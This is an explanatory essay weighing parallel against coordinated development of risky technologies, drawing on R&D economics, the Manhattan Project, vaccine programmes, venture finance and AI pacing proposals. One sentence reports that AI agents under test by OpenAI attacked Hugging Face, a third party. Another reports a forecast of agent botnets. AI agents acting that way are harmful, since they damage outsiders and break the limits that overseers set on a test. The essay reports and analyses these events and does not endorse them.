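# Parallel experimentation versus coordinated development of transformative technologies: which carries more risk?

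## What is being compared?

In parallel development, several teams pursue one technology at once, each independently controlled and funded. In coordinated development, the teams jointly decide the speed of the work, its safety measures or the release of its results. They may do this within a single project controlled by one organisation, or remain separate and accept a common rule. The choice matters most for transformative technologies, which can change how whole societies live, because a mistake with one can harm people far from the laboratory where it happened. The question of which arrangement makes a catastrophe or system-wide failure more likely has come up in some form for nuclear technology, vaccines, research on dangerous pathogens, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and artificial intelligence.

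An attempt is one team's effort to develop a technology, with its own decisions about speed and safety. Supporters of many attempts argue that because nobody knows beforehand which design will work, many teams should find a good one sooner than one team would. They add that independent teams notice errors that a single team overlooks. Supporters of coordination reply that each attempt adds another chance of disaster, and that rivalry makes each team less careful.

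In AI, both positions appeared in public in July 2026. *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses the push to restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, considers such models critical for security, innovation and competition. That month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research across the whole field. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that AI companies in democratic countries adopt common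 safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.

Some people who doubt such proposals still think the dangers are real. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous technology in few hands, is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. It favours resilience, which means spreading defences across society. People who agree on how dangerous the technology is can therefore still disagree about where to place the defences.

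### Five things that vary separately

The contrast between parallel and coordinated development runs together at least five questions:

- How many attempts are there?
- How alike are they? Teams that use the same design or the same supplier tend to succeed or fail together, a tendency known as correlation.
- Who decides on speed and release: each team for itself, one organisation for all of them, or a rule that all of them obey?
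- Do the teams share what they find, including their failures?
- Who bears the losses when an attempt goes wrong?

A single authority can run several lines of work at once. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, pursued more than one way of producing the material for a weapon. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to centralise the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level), points out that teams inside one project can still race against each other. It also describes an arrangement in which one project builds the models and many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. Customers would then have many products to choose from, but a fault in the shared models could reach all of them.

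Motor racing is the reverse case, in which fierce rivals share a speed limit. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, describes how Formula 1 drivers under a yellow flag slow down, line up behind a safety car and may not overtake. The teams keep their own cars and sponsors, and they still want to win. Siegler adds that the comparison with AI was imperfect in August 2026, since the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

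The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would come closer. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the plan would require risk assessments, independent audits, and outside evaluators with employee-level access. It would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days meant to stop a model from building its own successor without human involvement. It would also let regulators block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. The companies would stay separate, raising their own money and choosing their own designs, and would lose only part of their freedom over speed and release.

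Sharing is also a separate matter, because a firm can publish a safety technique without giving a competitor any say over its plans. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on such sharing when he describes a "race to the top" in which other companies adopt published safety methods and imitate responsible practices to attract staff. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. Forethought likewise lists incentives for competitors to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety work, but does not claim to know whether these are stronger than the incentives that drive a race to the bottom.

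How losses are allocated can change developers' behaviour even when their number, designs and independence stay the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms exposed to a common risk of disaster. In their model, a disaster affects the firms only by ending their future profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also took some of society's losses into account.

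The five are separate, but they can affect each other. For example, a common rule can reduce the number of attempts because complying with it costs money. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, makes this complaint about Amodei's plan in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from the start of December. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while the makers of many small, specialised models cannot, and he calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. The article also presents the opposing worry of safety advocates, that people can download small models and alter them until few safeguards remain. If Sacks is right about the costs, Amodei's company stands to gain. That is a reason to examine the details of the rule, but it does not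 prove that the danger is invented.

### Catastrophes, races and hazard rates

A catastrophe is harm so large or so irreversible that later successes cannot make up for it. An escaped pathogen that killed a large part of humanity would be one, since no later vaccine would bring back the dead. The term is narrower than "accident" or "expensive failure", which matters for any argument that a few great successes will outweigh many losses.

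A systemic failure spreads, or strikes many parts of a system at once, because the parts are linked or alike. Amodei's example is a swarm of AI agents that takes over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote in September 2026 that he feared this could become possible within six to twelve months and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a forecast by an interested party. Even if it came true, the failure would be systemic but not necessarily catastrophic, because societies can recover from very large financial losses.

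External losses fall on people other than the developer and its investors. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. Any damage to Hugging Face was an external loss, though according to Amodei the economic damage was minimal. A catastrophe would cause both kinds of loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a disaster caused by a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with human welfare, would harm the winner of the contest as well as the loser. A developer therefore has some selfish reason to be careful. But its share of the harm may be tiny compared with everyone else's, and a developer that considers only its own share will accept risks that the public would refuse.

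In a race, the first developer to finish wins a prize, so each gains from speed, as when two drug companies seek the same patent. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. If either of two firms would lose its customers by slowing down while the other continued at full speed, then full speed by both is an equilibrium, even if both would be better off at half speed. An equilibrium need not be good for the participants, and a situation may have more than one.

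The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, for example, the chance of getting through ten years unharmed is about 82%. In general, if λ(s) is the hazard rate at time s, the chance of reaching time t without a catastrophe is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds),

so that what counts is the whole accumulated exposure, both how high the rate climbs and how long it stays there. Fudenberg and Koh let the rate depend on a gap. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of public institutions, rises at a steady speed. While the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold, the hazard rate is zero. Above it the rate is positive, and it never falls as the gap widens. A pause in their model does not remove the danger at once, because capabilities that already exceed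 the threshold go on producing risk until safety catches up.

Treating the hazard rate as variable also counters the common view that a dangerous technology carries a fixed risk. Amodei recalls people who imagined building AI as rolling cosmic dice, with a set probability of disaster. He rejects this image because the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the choices that lower the risk are easier to make with many independent developers or with few.

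### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

The economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work on public goods is useful for this problem. Public goods benefit everyone in a group, whether or not they have contributed. The standard theory took the amount of such a good to be the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer added best-shot goods, where the largest single contribution determines the outcome, and weakest-link goods, where the smallest does. If three people contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the group gets 16 under the sum rule, 9 under best-shot and 2 under weakest-link.

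Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the story of Anarchia, a low-lying island that illustrates the weakest-link problem. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, and once the sea tops the lowest dyke, the whole island floods, however high the others are. Brooks also reproduces a simple two-player version from a textbook. Building costs each player 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both build. If both build, each ends up with 1. A player who builds alone loses 1, and a player who doesn't build gets 0. Both building is an equilibrium, but so is neither building, because a player who isn't confident that the other will build does better not to. (In a third equilibrium, each player builds with probability one half.) A player who expects the other to build with probability p can expect 2p − 1 from building, so building is the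 better choice only when p is above one half.

Free riding, or living off the contributions of others, is less tempting with a weakest-link good than with a best-shot good. Someone who slackens on a weakest-link good lowers his own protection along with everybody else's, while someone who expects another person to make the decisive effort on a best-shot good has little reason to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where participants moved one after another. The results strongly confirmed the prediction, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. That is mildly encouraging for safety, but it does not solve the problem of people wanting different amounts of protection. In Brooks's analysis, an islander who wants a high dyke builds only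 as high as his less worried neighbour does, and builds nothing if the neighbour wants no dyke.

A discovery that spreads is close to a best-shot good. Once one team has a vaccine that works and others may use it, the failed candidates have used up money and time but don't make it any less effective. The resemblance is weaker when secrecy or a restrictive patent limits who can use the discovery. Protection from a disaster that any one team can cause is close to a weakest-link good. If ten laboratories keep the same dangerous virus, the most careless one can expose the public to it, however careful the other nine are.

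If another team joins and the existing teams go on exactly as before, the best result cannot get worse and the lowest standard of care cannot improve, because the existing teams' results and standards still count. Much of the dispute arises because people who think about discovery focus on the best result, while people who think about disaster focus on the lowest standard of care.

Real technologies fit the two types only roughly. Brooks pointed out a flaw in the island story: an anxious inhabitant can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the border with his neighbour. On Brooks's square island, divided into two equal halves, this takes three side-lengths of dyke instead of the two needed for the coast alone, but the protection no longer depends on the neighbour. The case for resilience is similar, because a hospital with well-defended computers is safer whichever laboratory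 turns out to be careless. Separate protection isn't possible against some dangers. For example, a country cannot shield its own climate from another country's attempt at geoengineering.

The strongest single effort, or best shot, can also cause harm. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a conflict in which the attackers' side depends on its strongest effort and the defenders' side on its weakest. A discovery that helps attackers can spread as easily as a vaccine. Protection can sometimes come from a best shot too, as when one team finds a defence that everyone can copy. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools against badly built ones.

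Hirshleifer's distinction explains the disagreement but doesn't settle it. It doesn't weigh the two effects against each other, and the assumption that existing teams carry on as before is often false, since rivals may hurry, copy or learn from a newcomer. The weights also vary with the kind of work. Having ten teams instead of one design vaccine candidates on computers mainly raises the chance of finding a good one. If the teams grow the live virus, there are also nine more places from which it could escape.

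## When is it better to try several routes at once?

Ten teams are more likely than one to develop a vaccine, but they cost about ten times as much. Economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, studied this trade-off in the 1950s. They thought the Air Force planned its research too centrally. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that they did not think avoiding duplication was always good.

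One of them, Richard Nelson, turned this view into a mathematical model. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended running several projects at once when the sponsor wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the complete system. The sponsor pays for every project's cheap early stages and drops the weaker projects as the estimates improve. Nelson added that it may sometimes be worth developing several systems completely and then putting only the best one into production.

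The case for trying several routes at once depends on early work being informative. If a sponsor had to spend the full $100 million on a design before learning anything about it, a few cheap prototypes would not help in choosing. Nelson's colleague Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, looked for evidence in about fifty case studies, mostly of military projects. Initial plans were a poor guide, and only three of 24 weapon systems ended up with the engine first chosen for them. Early tests were often cheap. Testing a preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and allowed much better predictions than a design study alone, although serious problems could still appear after $150 million of spending. Klein compared the developer's task to solving a crime, where the aim is to eliminate suspects quickly. He also found that preliminary results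 were much cheaper, relative to the whole project, for missile guidance systems than for large solid-fuel engines.

### In parallel or one after another

In a journal version of his argument, published in 1961, Nelson used the example of a new fighter aircraft. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells it and adds an alternative that Nelson had left out. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. With probability 0.4 it turns out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise it is a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds n prototypes at once, all of them are poor with probability 0.6ⁿ, and the expected cost in millions of dollars is

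10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ.

A second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average by making the Air Force less likely to have to finish a poor design. Two prototypes are therefore faster and cheaper than one. A third saves only $7.2 million, so it is worth building only if finishing sooner has value. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, which makes three the best number of prototypes.

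Scherer's alternative is to build the prototypes in sequence. The Air Force tests one, completes it if it is good, and otherwise starts another, up to three in total. This plan costs the least but takes the longest.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Total with delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
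| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three in sequence | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

On these figures, building one prototype at a time is better than building two at once as long as a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer argues that the true loss from delay is the benefit people would have enjoyed in the meantime, so the more valuable the finished technology, the stronger the case for parallel work. Learning favours going in sequence if teams can apply what they learn from each failure to the next trial, but parallel trials become more attractive if teams learn from one another as they work.

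### How many routes?

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The second attempt adds 16 percentage points, the fifth about 8 and the tenth fewer than 3, because an extra attempt helps only if all the others fail. If a success is worth 100 to society and each attempt costs 5, the seventh attempt is barely worth making, since it adds 5.2 in expected value, and the eighth is not, since it adds only 4.2. If the success is worth 200, ten attempts are justified. These results depend on the attempts being independent, since ten attempts with the same fatal flaw are no better than one.

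According to Lenfle, RAND researchers found that the value of adding another route fell rapidly after three or four. The number can be much higher when success is rare, as in the search for new drug molecules. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for trials that cost $1,000 each and succeed one time in a hundred, where a success brings in $25,000 a year until the twenty-fifth year. If all the trials take place in the first year, the best number is 108, and the chance of at least one success is 66%. If a company can spread them over two years and stop after an early success, the best plan allows for up to 174, which raises the chance to 83%. The second year increases profits substantially, but a third or fourth adds little. Mixing parallel and sequential trials is therefore more profitable than running them all at once, but the average wait is longer.

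So far, every success has counted the same. In practice, results differ in quality, and the more they differ, the more there is to gain from choosing among several. Suppose one kind of design is equally likely to have any quality between 4 and 5, and another kind any quality between 3 and 6. A single design of either kind has an average quality of 4.5, but the best of five averages 4.83 for the first kind and 5.5 for the second. The wider spread also produces worse designs, but users can ignore those and pick the best. This reasoning doesn't extend to accidents, because the harm they do remains whichever design users pick.

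Profits from innovation are spread very unevenly. In the samples that Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of total profits. He simulated this by throwing darts at random at a board of 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. Hitting the same payoff again earned nothing. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, average net gains kept rising up to 100 throws, the most he tried, even though about 36 of them were repeats. At $8,000 a throw, 20 throws did better than 40. Scherer warns that such results are erratic because they depend so much on whether a dart hits one of the few large payoffs, and he concludes only that the best number of throws near break-even is between 15 and 40. Investors who back many young companies rely on the same unevenness, though they count only their own gains and losses.

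### Two publicly funded portfolios

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of parallel routes, and Nelson used it. In May 1942 the American authorities were supporting five ways of producing material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the scientists directing the effort, wrote that month that all five looked equally promising, and that discarding some might unknowingly commit the project to a slower method. He had good reason for caution, since according to Scherer the methods' perceived prospects changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation, one of the favourites in December 1941, proved so difficult that the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

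Lenfle's history shows that the Manhattan Project did more than run several routes and pick the best one. By the spring of 1944, none of the methods for enriching uranium was working well enough. The main bomb design, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another, was meant for either uranium or plutonium. Then the first reactor-made plutonium reached the Los Alamos laboratory, and its atoms were splitting spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have fizzled. The project now had no workable bomb design for plutonium and too little enriched uranium for the gun.

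The Manhattan Project's leaders solved the uranium problem by combining routes that had been competing. They revived thermal diffusion, a method they had discarded at the start, and ordered a plant of 21 copies of a small naval installation, to be ready in 90 days. The plant's slightly enriched uranium fed the other plants, and by April 1945 it was clear that the best sequence was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. For plutonium, Robert Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos within two weeks around implosion, a backup design in which explosives crush a plutonium core. The project cost about $2 billion and produced a uranium gun bomb, used on Hiroshima, and a plutonium implosion bomb, used on Nagasaki.

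Lenfle concludes that such a strategy needs a powerful central management that can see all the routes and move people between them. The evidence is one project with nearly unlimited resources, which people remember because it succeeded. Still, it is hard to imagine the three uranium methods being combined if rival companies had owned the plants, because each company would first have had to reveal how badly its own method was doing.

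The American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, Operation Warp Speed, began in May 2020 and combined central funding with separate ownership. Its six main candidates used three technologies:

- Moderna, and Pfizer with its partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein.
- AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used a harmless virus to carry the instructions.
- Novavax, and Sanofi with GSK, used the protein itself.

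The government's first large commitments ranged from about $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca to about $2.5 billion for Moderna, and totaled roughly $11 billion for all six vaccines. Pfizer financed its own development, and the government's commitment to it was an advance order for doses.

US regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, although no messenger RNA vaccine had been licensed before. They authorised Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022, but never AstraZeneca's, which many other countries used. Sanofi's candidate fell behind after producing a weak response in older adults. A government that had backed only the more established protein method, which Novavax and Sanofi used, would have waited much longer for a vaccine. The programme's extra risks were mostly financial. Companies manufactured doses before their trials had finished and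 would have had to discard them if a trial failed, but the general public received none until large trials had given results.

Both cases fit Nelson's conditions, and in both, delay led to deaths or seemed likely to decide a war. They also show how hard it is to rank the routes in advance. Neither case shows what a market would have done without a central sponsor choosing which routes to try.

### Do competing firms choose the right routes?

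Nelson thought his argument applied to markets too, and wrote in the 1961 article that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts." But a sponsor choosing a set of routes weighs each one by what it adds to the others, and a firm choosing its own route has no reason to do so.

The first problem is that too many firms may enter. In the earlier example, each attempt costs 5, succeeds with probability 0.2 and leads to an invention worth 100, and society does best with seven attempts. If anyone can enter and the successful firms share the prize equally, each of n identical firms can expect to receive 100 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/n. Firms keep joining as long as this exceeds 5, so nineteen enter. They are almost certain to produce the invention, but the expected surplus after costs falls from 44 to less than 4. Each newcomer counts its whole expected share of the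 prize as a gain, even though most of that share would otherwise have gone to the other firms.

Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, argued that rivalry can draw too much money into research even when inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions. The argument depends on free entry into a contest for the same invention. In the example above, if the winners could collect only half the social value, eight firms would still enter, one more than the best number. The waste would be small, and with an even smaller prize there would be too few attempts.

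In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) studied which projects firms choose. Their main model has two firms, both indifferent to financial risk. Only the better result has any value to society, and the firm that produces it receives all of that value. Unusual projects cost more than conventional ones. Under these assumptions, and some further conditions on how the results are distributed, the firms choose projects that are too similar.

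A simplified example shows why. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, which they split if both succeed. The popular route has a 50% chance of working, and it works for both firms or neither. An unpopular route has a 30% chance of working, independently of the popular one. If both firms take the popular route, the chance of an invention is 50% and each firm can expect 25. If one switches to the unpopular route, the chance of an invention rises to 65%, but the firm that switches can expect only 22.5. Its rival can expect 42.5, because it now often wins alone. Neither firm therefore switches, even though society would gain if one did.

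Dasgupta and Maskin found two other distortions when the firms' results are independent. Firms spend too much on improving their expected results, because each wants to win and it makes no difference to society which one does. They may also choose projects whose results are too variable. If one firm's quality is certain to fall between 4 and 5, a rival that chooses a range from 3 to 6 has a chance of beating even a 5. The finding about variability holds only if very good results are not too rare. Dasgupta and Maskin use "excessively risky" to mean that the quality of the research varies too much. Their model doesn't include accidents or bystanders, so it can't show whether competition makes research more dangerous to the public. They also don't claim to know whether markets spend too much on research overall, because their results point in different directions.

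Even if competition pushes firms towards the same projects, adding competitors can increase the variety of projects, though it can also increase the effort wasted on duplication. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) models identical firms that choose among many research paths of differing cost, only one of which will turn out to lead to the innovation. A firm may follow several paths, and two firms may follow the same one. In this model, a merger, which removes a competitor, reduces both variety and duplication. An earlier version (Letina, 2013) found that additional firms never reduce either and may increase both.

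Letina also separated the number of firms from the intensity of competition between them, and found that fiercer competition increases variety while reducing duplication. The example with two routes suggests why. If two successful firms undercut each other's prices until each keeps only 10 of the prize instead of 50, staying on the popular route is worth 5 to each firm and switching is worth 16.5. One of them therefore switches, because sharing a discovery has become much less attractive than making a different one. In Dasgupta and Maskin's formula for projects that either succeed or fail, the bias towards similar projects likewise shrinks when winning alone becomes more valuable relative to winning together.

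Firms also choose which problems to work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) conclude in *On the Direction of Innovation* that competitive markets put too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns, so researchers tackle the good problems too soon. A field can then look busy while firms leave other useful problems for later.

Scherer notes that a single organisation running many trials may favour certain broad approaches, which makes the trials more alike than one would expect from their number. Separate owners with different hunches could supply some of the missing variety, but they may still take the same routes. Evidence for trying parallel routes therefore isn't necessarily evidence for having competing owners.

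## Why do investors back many rival attempts, and which losses do they not bear?

Venture capital firms finance many of the rival companies that develop new technologies. They raise money from institutions such as pension funds, buy shares in young companies and hope to sell the shares later at a much higher price. In 1999 two venture firms, Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins, each invested $12.5 million in Google, which was entering a crowded search engine market. A third, Bessemer, passed up the chance to invest. By the time Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, the investment was worth over $4 billion, about 320 times what it had cost.

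### How venture finance works

Results like Google's are rare. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf examined American startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns. Many final values were missing and had to be estimated, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

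Even experienced investors struggle to pick winners. At one successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion, the partners scored each company when they first funded it. The scores had almost no relation to the eventual returns (a correlation of 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match). The data cover only companies the firm funded, so the partners may have been better at rejecting hopeless ones.

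Like the sponsor in Nelson's model, investors pay for early tests before they commit to a whole project. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 to bring to market and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result raises the chance of success to 10%. After a good result, investors can expect to make 0.1 × $10,000 − $110 = $890, and after a bad one they can stop. Before the test, the opportunity is worth 0.1 × $890 = $89, so any test that costs less than that is worth running. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but investors no longer spend $110 on projects that fail the test.

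Venture firms release money in stages. Each payment funds work meant to answer a question, such as whether the technology works or whether customers will buy it. If the answer is bad, the investors can refuse the next payment, replace the chief executive or push the company to change its plans. Some of the best venture firms are among those that abandon projects most often. Large corporations find it harder to abandon projects, partly because managers' careers depend on the ones they run.

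Contracts and company law limit the investors' losses further. Venture investors often hold convertible preferred stock, which lets them claim their money back from whatever a failed company has left. If the company succeeds, they can exchange it for ordinary shares and take part in the gains. The law also generally protects shareholders from a company's debts. An investor who puts in $10 million can normally lose no more than that, whatever damage the company does.

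Spreading money over many companies makes the risk of failure bearable for investors. Suppose a stake of 1 in a company returns 30 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an expected net gain of 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2. If the companies succeed or fail independently, a fund that backs ten has a 35% chance of seeing all of them fail, while a fund that backs a hundred has less than a 1% chance of losing money overall.

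### The portfolio argument

Some investors extend this reasoning from a fund to society as a whole. They argue that many risky bets are better than one because a few large successes make up for all the failures. Horowitz's business partner Marc Andreessen makes this case forcefully in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Like Nelson, he starts from uncertainty about what will work. He argues that the useful knowledge is spread among people close to the customers, and that a central planner has none of it. He therefore calls the market a "discovery machine", in which entrepreneurs try things and sellers who fail to attract customers either learn or leave.

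He next argues, citing the economist William Nordhaus, that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and the other 98% goes to society. He also argues that if AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, slowing it down would let people die, which he calls "a form of murder". For the same reason he rejects the precautionary principle, under which people hold back when they cannot rule out serious harm. He believes it would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire.

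In *Boom*, Hobart and Huber (2024), both partners in an investment firm, defend financial bubbles, periods when people invest heavily in a new field out of a shared and often exaggerated hope. In Lux Capital's *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress*, an interview about the book, Hobart points out that nobody would buy a spacesuit unless somebody else built a spacecraft. Similarly, cars sold better in towns with a petrol station, and petrol stations needed cars. A company that builds one part takes a much smaller risk if it expects others to build the rest. A bubble creates that expectation, so work that would otherwise happen in sequence, or never, happens all at once. Huber adds that bubbles raise a society's tolerance for risk.

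Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* applied the idea to AI in 2025, when OpenAI had made deals worth $1.4 trillion on reported revenue of $13 billion. The essay predicts that some companies will go bankrupt but leave useful things behind, as telecom companies did after the internet bubble of the 1990s. Their fibre-optic cables made later internet services cheap. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within about five years, so the essay argues that new power stations and chip factories are more likely to be of lasting use. It also supports investment in unproven kinds of chip, because funding a larger number of uncertain projects makes it more likely that one will succeed. *Top AI investors say maybe it's a bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that investors at a December 2025 conference also argued that "bubbles are good for innovation".

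Some evidence supports these claims. Kerr and colleagues compared companies that received venture money between 1986 and 1997 with companies of the same industry, age and starting size that did not. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, against 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the other group employed two-thirds as many as theirs had. Part of the difference may be because investors chose better companies. Kerr and colleagues also cite research on "hot" markets, when money is easy to raise. Companies first funded in hot markets failed more often, but those that succeeded were worth more when they were sold or listed on a stock exchange. This fits the view that bubbles pay for more experimental ideas.

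The claim that markets discover the best ideas is less convincing when companies need their first funding, because customers can't choose a product that nobody has paid to develop. In 2010 only 462 venture firms were active in the United States, and about 1,000 companies received venture money for the first time, out of more than 500,000 founded each year. Information technology and the life sciences received 78% of the money. After some early losses, venture investors largely stopped funding new ways to produce renewable energy, because testing them meant building large and expensive plants. A few hundred firms with similar tastes search more widely than one planner would, but their choices depend on what is cheap to test and quick to sell.

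The evidence in *Boom* has a different weakness. Two of its main cases, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each had a single government sponsor, so neither is evidence against a common plan. Apollo also had a deadline set by President Kennedy, which Hobart himself credits with signalling to everyone that it was time to build. *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, criticises its definition of a bubble as loose enough to include the Manhattan Project, and its coverage of ordinary manias and frauds as thin.

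### Gains and losses outside the portfolio

Suppose the company in the earlier bet also has a 0.005 probability of causing a loss of 1,000 to other people, perhaps by letting a pathogen escape. The investor still expects a net gain of 2, because it can lose only its stake of 1. The public's expected loss is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. The investor and the public together have an expected loss of 3, but the investor decides whether to fund the company.

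Andreessen would reply that outsiders also share in the benefits. If success gives users a gain of 60 beyond what they pay, the expected total rises by 0.1 × 60 = 6, from −3 to +3, which makes the company worth funding for society as well.

Nordhaus's research strengthens this reply. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) reports his estimate that innovators capture 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation, meaning its value to society above the cost of producing it. If the investor's expected gain of 2 were 2.2% of the surplus, the whole surplus would be about 91, and the company would be worth funding unless its chance of causing the disaster exceeded 9%. On such figures, investors fund too few risky companies. A bubble might partly correct this. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of Nordhaus's paper, suggests that the internet bubble arose partly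 because investors overestimated how much of the value innovators could keep, in which case their mistake funded things that mostly benefited other people.

However, Nordhaus's figure is an average for the American economy since the Second World War, and it measures how the gains from innovation are divided, not harm to bystanders or the value of any particular invention. The answer also depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a probability of about 1 in 11,000 would be enough to cancel a surplus of 91. The record of ordinary startups gives no good estimate of a probability that small, because very few of them could have caused such a disaster.

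Large public benefits also don't give the investor a reason to choose the safer way of producing them. Suppose a second design gives users the same gain of 60 and cannot cause the disaster, but returns 29 on success instead of 30. Choosing it would cost the investor 0.1 on average and save the public 5. An investor who considers only the return will prefer the more dangerous design. The portfolio argument leaves out this choice because it compares having the technology with not having it.

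Staged funding doesn't solve the problem, because investors mainly test whether a product works and will sell. They can shut down a company that harms others, but that doesn't recapture an escaped virus or delete copies of an AI model that people have already downloaded. Cheap tests can sometimes protect the public too. TerraPower, a nuclear startup, can simulate the inside of its reactor on supercomputers before anyone builds one. This spares investors the several billion dollars a trial plant would cost, and a failed simulation releases no radiation.

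Limited losses can also tempt a failing company to gamble. A company with three months of money left has little more to lose, even if its customers could lose a lot. The New Atlantis review gives the example of Theranos, a startup that promised comprehensive blood tests from a drop of blood and turned to fraud when its technology did not work. The review suggests that some employees might have gone along with the fraud hoping that a few more months of funding would bring the breakthrough. An investor with many other companies could bear the loss of one much more easily than a patient could bear the harm from a false test result.

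Customers put some pressure on companies to be careful. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from an American security think tank, predicts that businesses and governments will demand safer AI than consumers will, because they tend to be more risk-averse. But consumers often can't judge how safe a product is, and some of the danger falls on people who never bought it. When a company uses a model only internally, it may have no customers to complain, and the government may see little of what it does.

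### When one loss can end the portfolio

A fund can survive ninety failures out of a hundred because each failure costs it only one stake. It is in more trouble if one event hits most of its companies. Novitske (2026), in *I'm a VC who bets on AI*, for example, worries less that her AI companies will fail than that AI will succeed so well that it makes their business models irrelevant. Even then, her investors would lose no more than they had put in, and they could invest again elsewhere.

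Averages are a much poorer guide when a single loss makes all later bets impossible. Suppose a gambler stakes everything in each round, with a 0.9 probability of tripling the money and a 0.1 probability of losing it all. Each round multiplies the expected amount by 2.7, so after twenty rounds the expected fortune is more than 400 million times the original one. But the chance of still having any money is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a gambler who plays the twenty rounds only once will probably end up with nothing. The average is high because the few gamblers who win every round become extremely rich.

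Venture investors limit their losses from any one failure by putting a small part of their money into each company. This doesn't protect them if one company's technology causes a catastrophe. Even if they invested only 1% of a fund in that company, the catastrophe could destroy the fund's other companies, their customers, and much else that was never part of the investment, and no later success could make up for it.

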